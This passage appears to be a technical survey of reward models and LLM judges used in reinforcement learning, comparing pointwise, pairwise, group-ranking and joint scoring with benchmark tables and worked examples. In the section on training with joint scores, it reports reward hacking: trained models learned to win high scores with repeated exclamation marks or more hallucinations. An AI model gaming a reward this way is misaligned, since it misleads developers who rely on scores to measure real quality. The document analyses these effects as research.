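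Jia and colleagues therefore had a judge, gpt-oss-20b, assess the reasoning as well. In the pointwise version, it gave each response a score from 0 to 1. In the group version, it ranked all the responses with correct answers together and could declare ties. The ranking then became a score:

score = (responses ranked lower + ½ × responses tied) / (correct responses − 1)

The reward is this score minus the group's average. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Each response also gets 1 point for its correct answer.

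To measure stability, Jia and colleagues took eight responses to each of 500 prompts and ran the judging four times. The variance of a response's four rewards averaged 0.026 with pointwise scores and 0.016 with group rankings, about 38% lower.

Some of this reduction may come from how the rewards work. The judge never ranks a response with a wrong answer, or a correct response when all the others are wrong, so these responses always get a ranking reward of zero. These fixed zeros have no variance and lower the average variance. If only half of the responses were ranked, the variance among those would be 0.032, higher than the pointwise figure. Among ranked responses, the group rewards varied less than the pointwise rewards only if the judge ranked more than about 62% of all responses, and Jia and colleagues don't report that share.

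The prompts also differed in that only the group prompt included the correct answer to the question. Having that answer could make a judge's verdicts more consistent even if it read one response at a time.

### Steady rewards can be wrong

Razin and colleagues warn about low variance between the rewards for different responses, which is different from low variance between repeated scores of the same response. Training needs good and bad responses to get different rewards, and the same response to get roughly the same reward each time. A judge that gives every response a 5, or always prefers the longer one, is consistent but useless. A judge that gives a good and a bad response an 8 and a 3, then a 6 and a 4, then a 7 and a 5, is less consistent than either, but it ranks the good response higher every time.

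Real judges show the same problem. In *Reliability without Validity*, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was also among the lowest. Position bias could make group rankings look steady too, if every repeat listed the responses in the same order.

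*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately tests two qualities a good judge should have, steadiness (keeping its verdict when an edit doesn't affect quality) and sensitivity (changing its verdict when a small edit does). Judges that scored at least 0.90 for steadiness averaged 0.945 on that test but only 0.319 for sensitivity.

The training results are therefore more informative than the variance. Jia and colleagues counted an answer as reliable if it was correct and the reasoning supported it. On 2,500 test questions, the model trained with group rankings gave reliable answers 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for pointwise scores and 47.4% for a reward that checked only the final answer. Three other formulas for turning the rankings into rewards also beat the pointwise scores, each reaching at least 53.2%.

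The model trained with group rankings beat the one trained with pointwise scores mostly by getting more answers right. Correct answers with contradictory reasoning were rare for both, at 1.5% with pointwise scores and 1.2% with group rankings. More than half of its lead came from WeMath, one of the five benchmarks, where it was 7 points ahead. Group ranking seems to have been the better reward in this experiment, but the correct answer in the judge's prompt may have contributed as much as the other responses did.

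## A reward model that reads all the responses in one pass

GRRM writes out a comparison of the translations before it scores them. A scalar reward model can also read a whole group of responses, but it outputs only scores. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes one for images, video and text that scores every response in a single forward pass, or one run of the input through the network. The researchers built it on two small vision-language models, Molmo2-4B from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen3-VL-4B from Alibaba.

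### From four responses to four scores

The joint scorer works in four steps:

1. The input begins with the prompt, including any image or video, which the model converts into tokens.
2. The responses follow one after another, with a special separator token between them.
3. The network processes the whole sequence and produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which carries information about that token and the ones before it.
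4. A small added network reads the hidden state at the end of each response and turns it into a score.

Four responses therefore get four scores from one pass. The training loss treats these scores as a contest that the best response should win:

loss = −log(exp(s_best) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)))

Suppose the egg answers A, B, C and D get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and A is labeled as the best. The fraction, which is the probability the model gives A, is 0.64, and the loss is 0.44. The next training step pushes A's score up with a force of 0.36 and pushes B, C and D down with forces of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so B, which has the highest score of the three, gets most of the downward push.

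With only two responses, the formula becomes

loss = −log(exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))) = log(1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

which is the Bradley-Terry loss. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.31, as before. On pairs, then, the joint scorer differs from an ordinary scalar reward model only in what it reads.

The loss ignores the order of the losing responses, so swapping the scores of B and D would leave it unchanged. The researchers also tried the Plackett-Luce loss, which trains the model to pick the best response, then the best of the remaining ones, and so on down the ranking. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 63.8% with this loss and 64.8% with the simpler loss. A single benchmark, where Plackett-Luce did 6.2 points worse, accounts for the whole difference, so this is weak evidence that the full ranking is useless for training.

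### What the first response can't see

Both base models use causal attention, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If the responses are in the order A, B, C, D, the network scores A from only the prompt and A itself, so the first response in every list effectively gets a pointwise score. The network scores B with A also in context, C with A and B, and D with A, B and C.

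The model can still compare every pair, but only the later response's score can reflect the comparison. Suppose answer A says six minutes and answer C says ten. If A comes first, the model can lower C's score because C contradicts A. If C comes first and gets a generous score, the model can't lower it after reading A and can only give A an even higher one.

The researchers shuffle the responses during training. This keeps the model from learning that the best response tends to be in a particular place, and gives it practice at scoring good and bad responses in every position. Even with shuffling, the model scores the first response without having read the others. The researchers don't report how much the scores still change when the same responses are reordered. Averaging the scores over all four rotations of the list would help, but it takes four passes, as many as scoring the responses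 separately.

Results from search give some idea of how large such effects can be. *ResRank* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a document ranker that also uses causal attention and reads up to 100 candidates in one pass. It compares each document with a summary taken from the end of the input, after the network has read the whole list. Its average NDCG@10 over eight datasets still fell from 0.544 with the documents in keyword-search order to 0.516 in random order and 0.482 in reversed keyword-search order.

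Part of that drop may come from the order of the documents rather than from which documents can attend to which. A keyword search tends to put relevant documents first, so the ranker may have learned to favor early positions. Ke and colleagues list training that ignores order as future work, so their model apparently wasn't trained on shuffled documents. The joint scorer should be less sensitive to order, but how much less is unknown.

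### Joint and separate scoring compared

For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained a joint scorer and a separate scorer from each base model on the same 73,000 examples. The separate scorer read one response at a time and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Four of the six benchmarks contain pairs of responses. Three of these are about images, including *Multimodal RewardBench*, which has 5,211 pairs on subjects from general knowledge to safety. The fourth, VideoRewardBench, has 1,563 pairs. The other two benchmarks, MR²Bench-Image and MR²Bench-Video, are new and contain sets of four responses.

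| Base model | Joint scoring | Separate scoring | Where joint scoring did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 64.8% | 54.0% | All six benchmarks |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.1% | 63.0% | Both best-of-4 sets and VideoRewardBench |

With Qwen, separate scoring did slightly better than joint scoring on all three sets of image pairs. A developer who tested only Qwen on image pairs would have concluded that joint scoring doesn't help.

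The two joint scorers are almost equally accurate, while the separate ones are nine points apart. Molmo's separate scorer was only about 12 points above the 41.7% average that guessing would give on these benchmarks. The researchers think the benefit of seeing the other responses depends on the base model's abilities. They may be right, but the separate version of Molmo may also simply have trained badly. The researchers chose the scoring network's design by testing joint scorers on these same six benchmarks, and changing one mathematical function in it lowered the joint scorer's average from 64.8% to 60.5%. A similar search for the separate scorer might have closed some of the 10.8-point gap between the two.

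With Qwen, joint scoring won on both best-of-4 sets, which fits the idea that it is more useful when there are more responses to compare. But two base models are too few to establish this, and MR²Bench-Image has only 240 items, which gives a standard error of about 3 points at an accuracy of around 50%.

### The loss and the input changed together

When a training example has more than two responses, the joint scorer differs from the separate one in both its input and its loss. Such examples make up 35% of the full training data. If the smaller set had a similar mix, the two losses were identical on most examples, so the input is the more likely source of the difference in results. The researchers could have checked this by training the separate scorer with the joint scorer's loss, which needs only N scores and works the same way whether the network computes them together or separately.

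In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) ran this kind of test on film and book recommendations. Their models read a user's history and 25 candidates in one pass and learned from a loss that compares the candidates' scores. In one version, each candidate could attend to earlier candidates. In the other, a mask blocked attention between candidates, and every candidate got the same position numbers, as if it came directly after the user's history, so its score depended only on the history and the candidate itself.

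| Task and base model | NDCG@10: earlier candidates visible | NDCG@10: hidden | Agreement across orders: visible | Agreement across orders: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Llama 3B | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Films, Mistral 7B | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| Books, Llama 3B | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.776 | 0.983 |
| Books, Mistral 7B | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.741 | 0.985 |

Agreement is the Kendall correlation between rankings of the same candidates presented in different orders. Hiding the other candidates lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05 and made the rankings almost independent of order. In a test with Llama on films, using the mask without changing the position numbers lowered accuracy by the same amount, so the loss seems to come from hiding the other candidates.

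Seeing the competitors therefore helped in all four cases, even with the loss held fixed. The benefit was modest, closer to Qwen's 2 points than to Molmo's 11, though the measures differ. Recommendation is also a different task, since two answers about boiling an egg can contradict each other in a way two films can't, so reading responses together might help more.

### Why one model scores both 64.8% and 71.2%

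The joint Molmo2-4B scorer averages 71.2% in the main results, but that version was trained on all 436,000 examples, about six times as many as in the controlled comparison. The extra data raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 62.5% on MR²Bench-Image and from 47.1% to 50.7% on MR²Bench-Video. Comparing its 71.2% average with the separate scorer's 54.0% would therefore credit joint scoring with the effect of more data. Without a separate scorer trained on the full set, it is impossible to tell whether more data would widen or narrow the gap between the formats.

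Oddly, Qwen's joint scorer averages 65.1% in both the main results and the controlled comparison. The extra data may not have helped Qwen at all, or the researchers may have used the same trained model in both places. If that model was trained on all the data and the separate scorer on only 73,000 examples, even the 2-point lead would overstate the advantage of joint scoring.

The average of 71.2% was the highest among the open models the researchers compared, but they left out at least one strong competitor. *BaseReward* (2025), which they cite for its similar scoring network, reported the best results up to then on the same three sets of image pairs. One of those sets is a benchmark from *MM-RLHF*, which also released preference data that the joint scorer trained on. The joint scorer trained on the smaller dataset got 88.8% on that benchmark, 15 points more than on any other. This shared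 source affects comparisons with outside models more than the comparison between joint and separate scoring, because both of those versions had the same training data.

### The two MR²Bench tests

The researchers built best-of-4 tests because existing benchmarks for images and video mostly contain pairs of responses. MR²Bench-Image has 80 items in each of three categories, which are questions about images, reasoning, and safety. People ranked responses from eight models, and each item uses four of those responses.

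MR²Bench-Video has 495 items drawn from a much larger collection. About 1,100 crowdworkers watched videos and compared pairs of answers from 19 models, making 94,000 judgments. The researchers combined these judgments into rankings with a method meant to remove noise and contradictions. The joint scorer trained on the full data ordered 77.4% of pairs correctly but picked the best of four answers only 50.7% of the time. To pick the best answer, it must rank that answer above each of the other three. If its errors on those three pairs were independent, it would succeed about 46% of the time, which is close to the actual result.

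These sets also made it possible to compare two ways of using judges that generate text. One was a round robin of six comparisons. In the other, the judge read all four responses and named the best. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

| Judge | Image: pairs | Image: all four | Video: pairs | Video: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
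| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 70.0 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8 | 67.5 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0 | 52.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 40.0 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

For the three proprietary models, comparing the four responses in six pairs worked hardly better than reading them all at once, and very slightly worse on video. The open models varied more. R1-Reward, which was trained specifically for evaluation, lost 18.8 points on images when it read all four responses together, presumably because it was trained to judge pairs. Model size doesn't explain these differences, since the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 lost 12.9 points on images while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen gained 6.7.

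GPT-5 also beat the joint scorer on images, 87.1% to 62.5%. On video the two scored about the same, although the joint scorer has only 4 billion parameters and writes no text.

### Where the savings come from

Joint scoring of four responses about a video was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring and took a quarter of the arithmetic operations. For four responses about an image, it was about twice as fast. For two responses, it was about 1.9 times as fast.

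Video benefits most because the shared part of the input is so long. Suppose a video takes 12,000 tokens and each answer takes 100. Scoring four answers separately means processing the video four times, which takes 48,400 tokens, 3.9 times as many as the 12,400 needed to score them together. For the four 500-token text responses in the earlier example, scoring them together only reduces the total from 2,400 tokens to 2,100.

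The base model also affects how much compute is needed, because models convert images and video into tokens differently. Molmo2's inputs averaged about 2,600 tokens for images and 12,500 for video. Qwen3-VL's averaged about 4,900 for images and 2,200 for video, so with Qwen the image benchmarks took more compute than the video ones.

This saving doesn't require the responses to attend to one another. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) puts a prompt and all its responses in one sequence, with a mask that lets each response attend to the prompt but not to the other responses. The results are the same as with separate processing, but the model processes the prompt only once. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) had used the same idea for pairs, with software that skips the masked parts of the calculation. Both methods were designed for preference training, but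 a scalar reward model could use such a mask when scoring.

In Cho's test on questions about images, packing two responses together cut peak memory use by 36% and training time by 20%. Using the freed memory for larger batches would cut training time to about half.

Packing can also backfire. The cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence length, and by Cho's formula, putting K responses in one sequence lowers that cost only if

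prompt + all responses < √K × (prompt + longest response)

with everything measured in tokens. For four answers about the 12,000-token video, the left side is 12,400 and the right side is 24,200, so packing pays. For the text example, the left side is 2,100 and the right side is 1,200, and attention would cost about three times as much. Attention is only a small part of the total cost at such short lengths, but it becomes a large part when responses run to many thousands of tokens. Cho therefore warns that the method may not help with reasoning models, which write very long responses.

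### Training a model with the joint scores

The researchers then used GRPO to train Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended prompts about images and video, with four responses per prompt. GPT-4 graded the results on three benchmarks of open-ended answers:

| Reward | WildVision (win rate) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 54.6% | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Separate scorer | 55.8% | 91.6 | 4.17 |
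| Joint scorer | 60.2% | 97.0 | 4.25 |

The model trained with the joint scorer also kept its performance on 24 standard multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks, while the one trained with the separate scorer got worse on several.

The researchers tried four training configurations with the separate scorer before choosing a result to report. Two ended in reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. One of these models answered everything with repeated exclamation marks, and the other's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. They conclude that rewards based on separate scores are unstable and that the joint scorer avoids the problem by comparing responses.

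That conclusion is less secure because the training settings differed. With the joint scorer, the researchers updated all of the model's weights outside its vision component, using a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty with a weight of 0.05 for drifting from the model's original behavior. None of the four runs with the separate scorer used this combination. The run in the table updated only a small set of added weights, at half the learning rate, so it probably changed the model less, for better or worse. Two other runs updated the full weights. One had a weaker penalty of 0.02 and led to the rise in hallucinations. The other had a much stronger penalty of 0.5 and a tenth of the joint run's learning rate, and its WildVision win rate ended slightly below where it started.

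The two scorers' accuracy also matters. If the separate scorer was the Molmo version that averaged 54.0%, a model trained on its scores would probably do badly whatever the format. Qwen's two scorers were only 2 points apart, so using them would have been a fairer test.

The paper also notes that the joint scorer's average reward rose steadily during training, while the separate scorer's did not. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results, because the joint scorer's loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare.

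## Reward models trained on comparisons and used on one response at a time

A joint scorer reads all the responses together every time it is used, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model needs two responses only during training and afterwards scores each one alone. If a judge that writes out its reasoning could be trained the same way, developers might keep some of the benefit of comparison without having to show the judge several responses whenever they need a reward. Whether this works depends partly on what a reward model can learn from comparisons that it can't learn from ratings.

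### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each on five qualities, including helpfulness, on a five-point scale. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call a tie.

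Three to five people labeled most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and averaged them. They dropped pairs where those three verdicts still differed widely or averaged out to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested it on RewardBench:

| Training labels | Responses read at once | Accuracy |
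|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | one | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | one | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss weighted by strength | one | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | one | 93.7% |
| Comparisons, model names the winner | two | 90.0% |
| Comparisons, model also writes a justification | two | 88.1% |

The weighted loss multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

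loss = strength × log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

With this loss, comparisons worked about as well as ratings. Training on both kinds of label scored 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone, a difference of about 20 of the 2,985 pairs. The gain is weak evidence that the labels complement each other, because two other versions of the Bradley-Terry loss gave no improvement when training started from the ratings model.

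The models that read two responses at once did worst, although they learned from the same comparisons. They also had to produce their verdicts as text, and 6,766 training pairs may have been too few for them to learn to do that well, so the result doesn't show that seeing a second response makes judgment worse.

Another advantage of ratings is that a score can be interpreted on its own. The ratings model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and these can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend ratings for filtering data and the Bradley-Terry model for reinforcement learning.

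### Why people prefer one of two equally rated responses

When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs. The researchers attribute this to the five-point scale being too coarse to record small differences.

However, keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each pair could produce many such preferences by chance. If annotators saw no difference and flipped a coin between the two "slightly better" options, three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree. All of these pairs would look like consistent preferences. The 45.5% is therefore weak evidence that people saw real differences, though some of them surely did.

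The ratings also weren't strictly pointwise, since annotators could see both responses. The difference between the two ratings correlated at 0.90 with preference strength. The experiment mostly compares two ways of recording a judgment rather than two ways of reading responses.

### How IRPM learns from pairs

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train a judge that writes critiques. IRPM stands for Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling. For each pair of responses that people have compared, the training works as follows:

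1. The judge reads the prompt and the preferred response, and writes several critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. Random sampling makes the critiques and scores differ.
2. It does the same for the rejected response, without seeing the preferred one.
3. Software compares each score with the average score of the other response. A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the preferred response's average, and −1 otherwise.
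4. GRPO makes the critiques and scores with higher rewards more likely. It calculates the advantages separately for each response.

Suppose the judge writes three critiques of each of two egg answers, and people preferred A:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (six minutes) | 9, 7, 5 | 7 | +1, +1, −1 |
| C (ten minutes) | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | −1, +1, +1 |

A's advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Training makes the critique that gave A a 5 and the one that gave C an 8 less likely. If the critique that gave C an 8 had praised its clear instructions and the one that gave it a 4 had questioned the ten-minute cooking time, the judge would learn to check the cooking time even when scoring C alone.

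If the annotators marked A as "much better", the required gap grows by one point. A's scores must then exceed 7 and C's must fall below 6, so only the 9 and the 4 earn +1. Song and colleagues left out pairs with only a slight preference, which raised average accuracy on two benchmarks by 2.2 points. Adjusting the gap to the strength of the preference added another 1.1 points.

### Rewards that stop growing

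Song and colleagues also tried rewarding each score with its average Bradley-Terry probability of beating the other response's scores. In the egg example, A's scores of 9, 7 and 5 would get rewards of 0.89, 0.65 and 0.35. Training collapsed with this method. A larger gap always increased the reward, even when the order was already right, so the scores drifted toward the extremes. A fixed threshold removes that incentive because a 10 gets no more reward than a 9.

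*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a judge of generated images, with nearly the same remedy. The judge also scores each candidate separately. A score for the preferred candidate is rewarded only if it is above the other candidate's average score, and a score for the other candidate only if it is below the preferred candidate's average.

However, the threshold can prevent the judge from learning from a pair it got completely wrong. Suppose the judge gives A, the better response, scores of 3, 4 and 5 and gives C scores of 7, 8 and 9. All six scores receive a reward of −1, so all the advantages are zero. The Bradley-Terry reward would still have been higher for A's 5 than for its 3.

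Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the threshold doesn't ensure that a score means the same thing for different prompts. IRPM's scoring instructions describe what each range of scores means, which may keep the scale consistent, but its benchmarks only compare responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to filter data with a score cutoff would need to test consistency across prompts separately.

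### IRPM against judges that compare

The table shows accuracy in percent. PPE is a collection of human preferences and of responses with checkable answers. A tie between IRPM's scores counts as half correct.

| Judge | Responses read at once | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | PPE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | one | 76.8 | 68.9 | 85.2 | 64.2 | 73.8 |
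| IRPM-32B | one | 79.6 | 74.6 | 87.3 | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| IRPM-32B, average of eight scores | one | 84.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 71.7 | 81.4 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | two | 90.3 | 71.4 | 93.6 | 71.8 | 81.8 |

IRPM nearly matches the strongest pairwise judge, but only when it scores each response eight times. For eight responses, that takes 64 calls, more than comparing every pair in both orders. With two scores per response, or 16 calls, IRPM's average is 79.6%.

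Averaging eight scores cut the tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47%, which Song and colleagues consider a key reason for the 4.2-point gain in accuracy. Even if all the broken ties had been resolved correctly, they would have added less than 4 points, so averaging must also have corrected some verdicts that weren't ties.

IRPM's advantage over other pointwise judges is smaller than the headline figure. The 8-billion-parameter IRPM beat TIR-Judge, a judge of the same size that can run code, by an average of 2.8 points on three benchmarks. That average excludes the part of PPE with checkable answers, where TIR-Judge led by 1.6 points. PaTaRM, another pointwise judge trained on pairs, scored slightly higher than IRPM of the same size on RM-Bench and slightly lower on RewardBench.

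A fairer test of the format used the same 21,000 pairs to train three versions of Qwen3-32B. The pairwise judge averaged 77.7% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, IRPM 77.1% and a Bradley-Terry model 71.6%. The pairwise judge led IRPM by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, while IRPM led by 3.5 on JudgeBench. Chance could explain IRPM's lead on JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, but is less likely to explain the pairwise judge's lead on RM-Bench, which is much larger. With a smaller Qwen model and equal numbers of sampled critiques during training, the pairwise judge led in all three settings, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Scoring responses one at a time therefore kept most of the pairwise judge's accuracy, but seeing a second response still seems to have helped a little.

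The written critiques account for part of IRPM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model. When Song and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version to give only a score, its average on these two benchmarks fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. Untrained small judges had often done worse when they wrote an explanation, so training may be what makes the critiques useful.

### Training a chatbot with IRPM

Song and colleagues then used IRPM to train Qwen2.5-7B on general questions. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, which was higher than with a Bradley-Terry model or with RRM, a pairwise judge. When IRPM gave each response four scores, accuracy reached 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

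For each group of eight responses, RRM compared every response with four others, which took 32 comparisons. IRPM needed 8 evaluations when it scored each response once, but its best result, which beat RM-R1, came from scoring each response four times. That takes 32 evaluations, so the result used about as much computing power as the pairwise judges.

These are the times for judges built on the same Qwen model:

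| Reward | Training the judge | Training the chatbot | Judging per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours in the first chatbot run, and reusing the judge saves more time with each further run. The Bradley-Terry model took much less time than either, at 59 hours in total.

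### Training both kinds of judge in J1

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pairwise and pointwise judges to reason before judging. The pairwise judge takes two responses and gives a verdict, while the pointwise judge takes one and gives it a real-valued score. Both learned from pairs with a known winner, so the pointwise judge needed no ratings. During training, the judges learned to write out criteria and to compare responses with reference answers they generated themselves.

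The pointwise judge produced fewer ties and more consistent verdicts than the pairwise one. The consistency follows from scoring each response separately. The smaller number of ties is more surprising, but using real-valued scores probably helped reduce them.

The 2026 version of *J1* describes a 32-billion-parameter judge that learned both tasks from synthetic data alone. It beat the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks. This judge is the J1 entry in the table above, and it outperformed IRPM's single scores on every benchmark there except JudgeBench.

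Different scoring rules may explain that exception. The smaller J1-Llama-8B got 42.0% on JudgeBench, below the 50% expected from guessing. This could happen if a verdict counted as correct only when it was right with the two responses shown in both orders, which would lower the score expected from guessing to 25%. Position bias would then lower the scores of pairwise judges but not pointwise ones. On the other three benchmarks, J1-Llama-8B was 2 to 8 points more accurate than the IRPM judge built on the same Llama model.

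### What DeepSeek-GRM means by pointwise

DeepSeek-GRM (2025), a judge with 27 billion parameters, writes principles for judging the responses to a prompt, then critiques and scores them. DeepSeek calls the method pointwise because each response gets its own reward, as Graphcore Research's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* explains. But the judge can read one response or several at once. According to another summary, *Inference Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, it gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10, however many it reads.

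"Pointwise" here describes the output. When DeepSeek-GRM reads two responses together, it scores pairwise in the sense used so far. Song and colleagues classify it as pairwise, apparently because of how many responses it reads. Anyone who needs a reward that doesn't change with the other candidates should check whether the judge's prompt includes them, whatever the method is called.

DeepSeek-GRM also improves when it judges the same responses several times. Its average score on RewardBench and PPE rose by 2.2 points with 32 samples, while IRPM's rose by 4.2 points with eight. IRPM may have gained more because it had more ties to break, as ties might be less common when a judge sees both responses, but the two judges also differ in their base model and training.

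### Verdicts that reverse with order

Bai and colleagues chose single-image rewards partly because pairwise verdicts can contradict each other. They showed judges pairs of edited images in both orders. The last column is calculated from their figures, using the fact that a verdict that changes when the order is swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Verdict reversed | Accuracy when the verdict held |
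|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

When its verdicts did not reverse, Qwen3-VL-8B was as accurate as the much larger model, so most of its disadvantage came from reversals. Random verdicts would reverse half the time, and Qwen3.5-9B did little better than guessing even when its verdicts were consistent. Its 54.7% is a reason not to use it for these comparisons, but it is weak evidence about how well a competent model judges pairs.

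A developer can count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the order is reversed, but that means judging every pair twice, and large groups already contain many pairs. Bai and colleagues trained some image generators with groups of 24 images. Comparing every pair in such a group would take 276 calls in one order or 552 in both, while scoring each image separately takes 24.

Their own judge starts from Qwen3.5-9B and writes a checklist for each image before scoring it. They trained it first on about 48,000 cases with checklists and scores, then on about 4,000 pairs. On one benchmark of generated images, counting ties as half correct, its accuracy rose from 53.5% before training to 62.8% after the first stage and 63.9% after the second, so most of the improvement came from the scored examples. The original Qwen3.5-9B got 64.5%, apparently by comparing the images. Training therefore only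 brought separate scoring up to about the level the original model reached through comparison. The pairs helped more on a benchmark of edited images, where the second stage raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2%.

### Unusable verdicts and the cost of checklists

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that needs even less compute. Qwen3-1.7B processes one response and one criterion at a time, and a small classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion. The reward is a weighted average over all the criteria.

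They compared this judge with Rubric-RM, which reads a rubric and two responses and writes which response is better. The table gives results on their two test sets:

| Judge | PointRubric: usable outputs | PointRubric: accuracy on those | RaR-Science: usable outputs | RaR-Science: accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-4B | 62.7% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 39.6% | 57.5% | 40.1% | 52.3% |
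| Classifier on Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 92.4% | 100% | 88.8% |

Unusable outputs are a problem in training because they provide no reward. They also occur when a model judges one response at a time. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote its verdicts on single responses as text, 5% were unusable on a larger version of the science test. The classifier avoids the problem because it outputs a number directly.

The difference in accuracy is even less informative about the two formats, because GPT-4o's labels determined which response counted as better. The classifier, unlike Rubric-RM, was trained on GPT-4o's labels for other questions in the same datasets.

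Xie and colleagues point out that comparing every pair in a group of four responses takes six comparisons, while evaluating each response separately takes only four evaluations. But with about 7.7 criteria per response, those four evaluations take about 31 runs of the classifier. These runs may take less compute than six written comparisons because the classifier generates no text, but the study doesn't report timings for Rubric-RM. The main saving it reports, a 10.7-fold reduction in judging time, is relative to an 8-billion-parameter judge that also reads one response at a time.

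Training with the small classifier as the reward raised a language model's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with the larger judge, which writes its verdicts, reached 0.594, but the test had only 100 questions, so the difference could be chance. A classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the small one on fixed responses, yet training with it reached only 0.506. In the eight groups of responses that Xie and colleagues examined, this larger classifier gave nearly the same reward to every response in a group, which gave GRPO little training signal.
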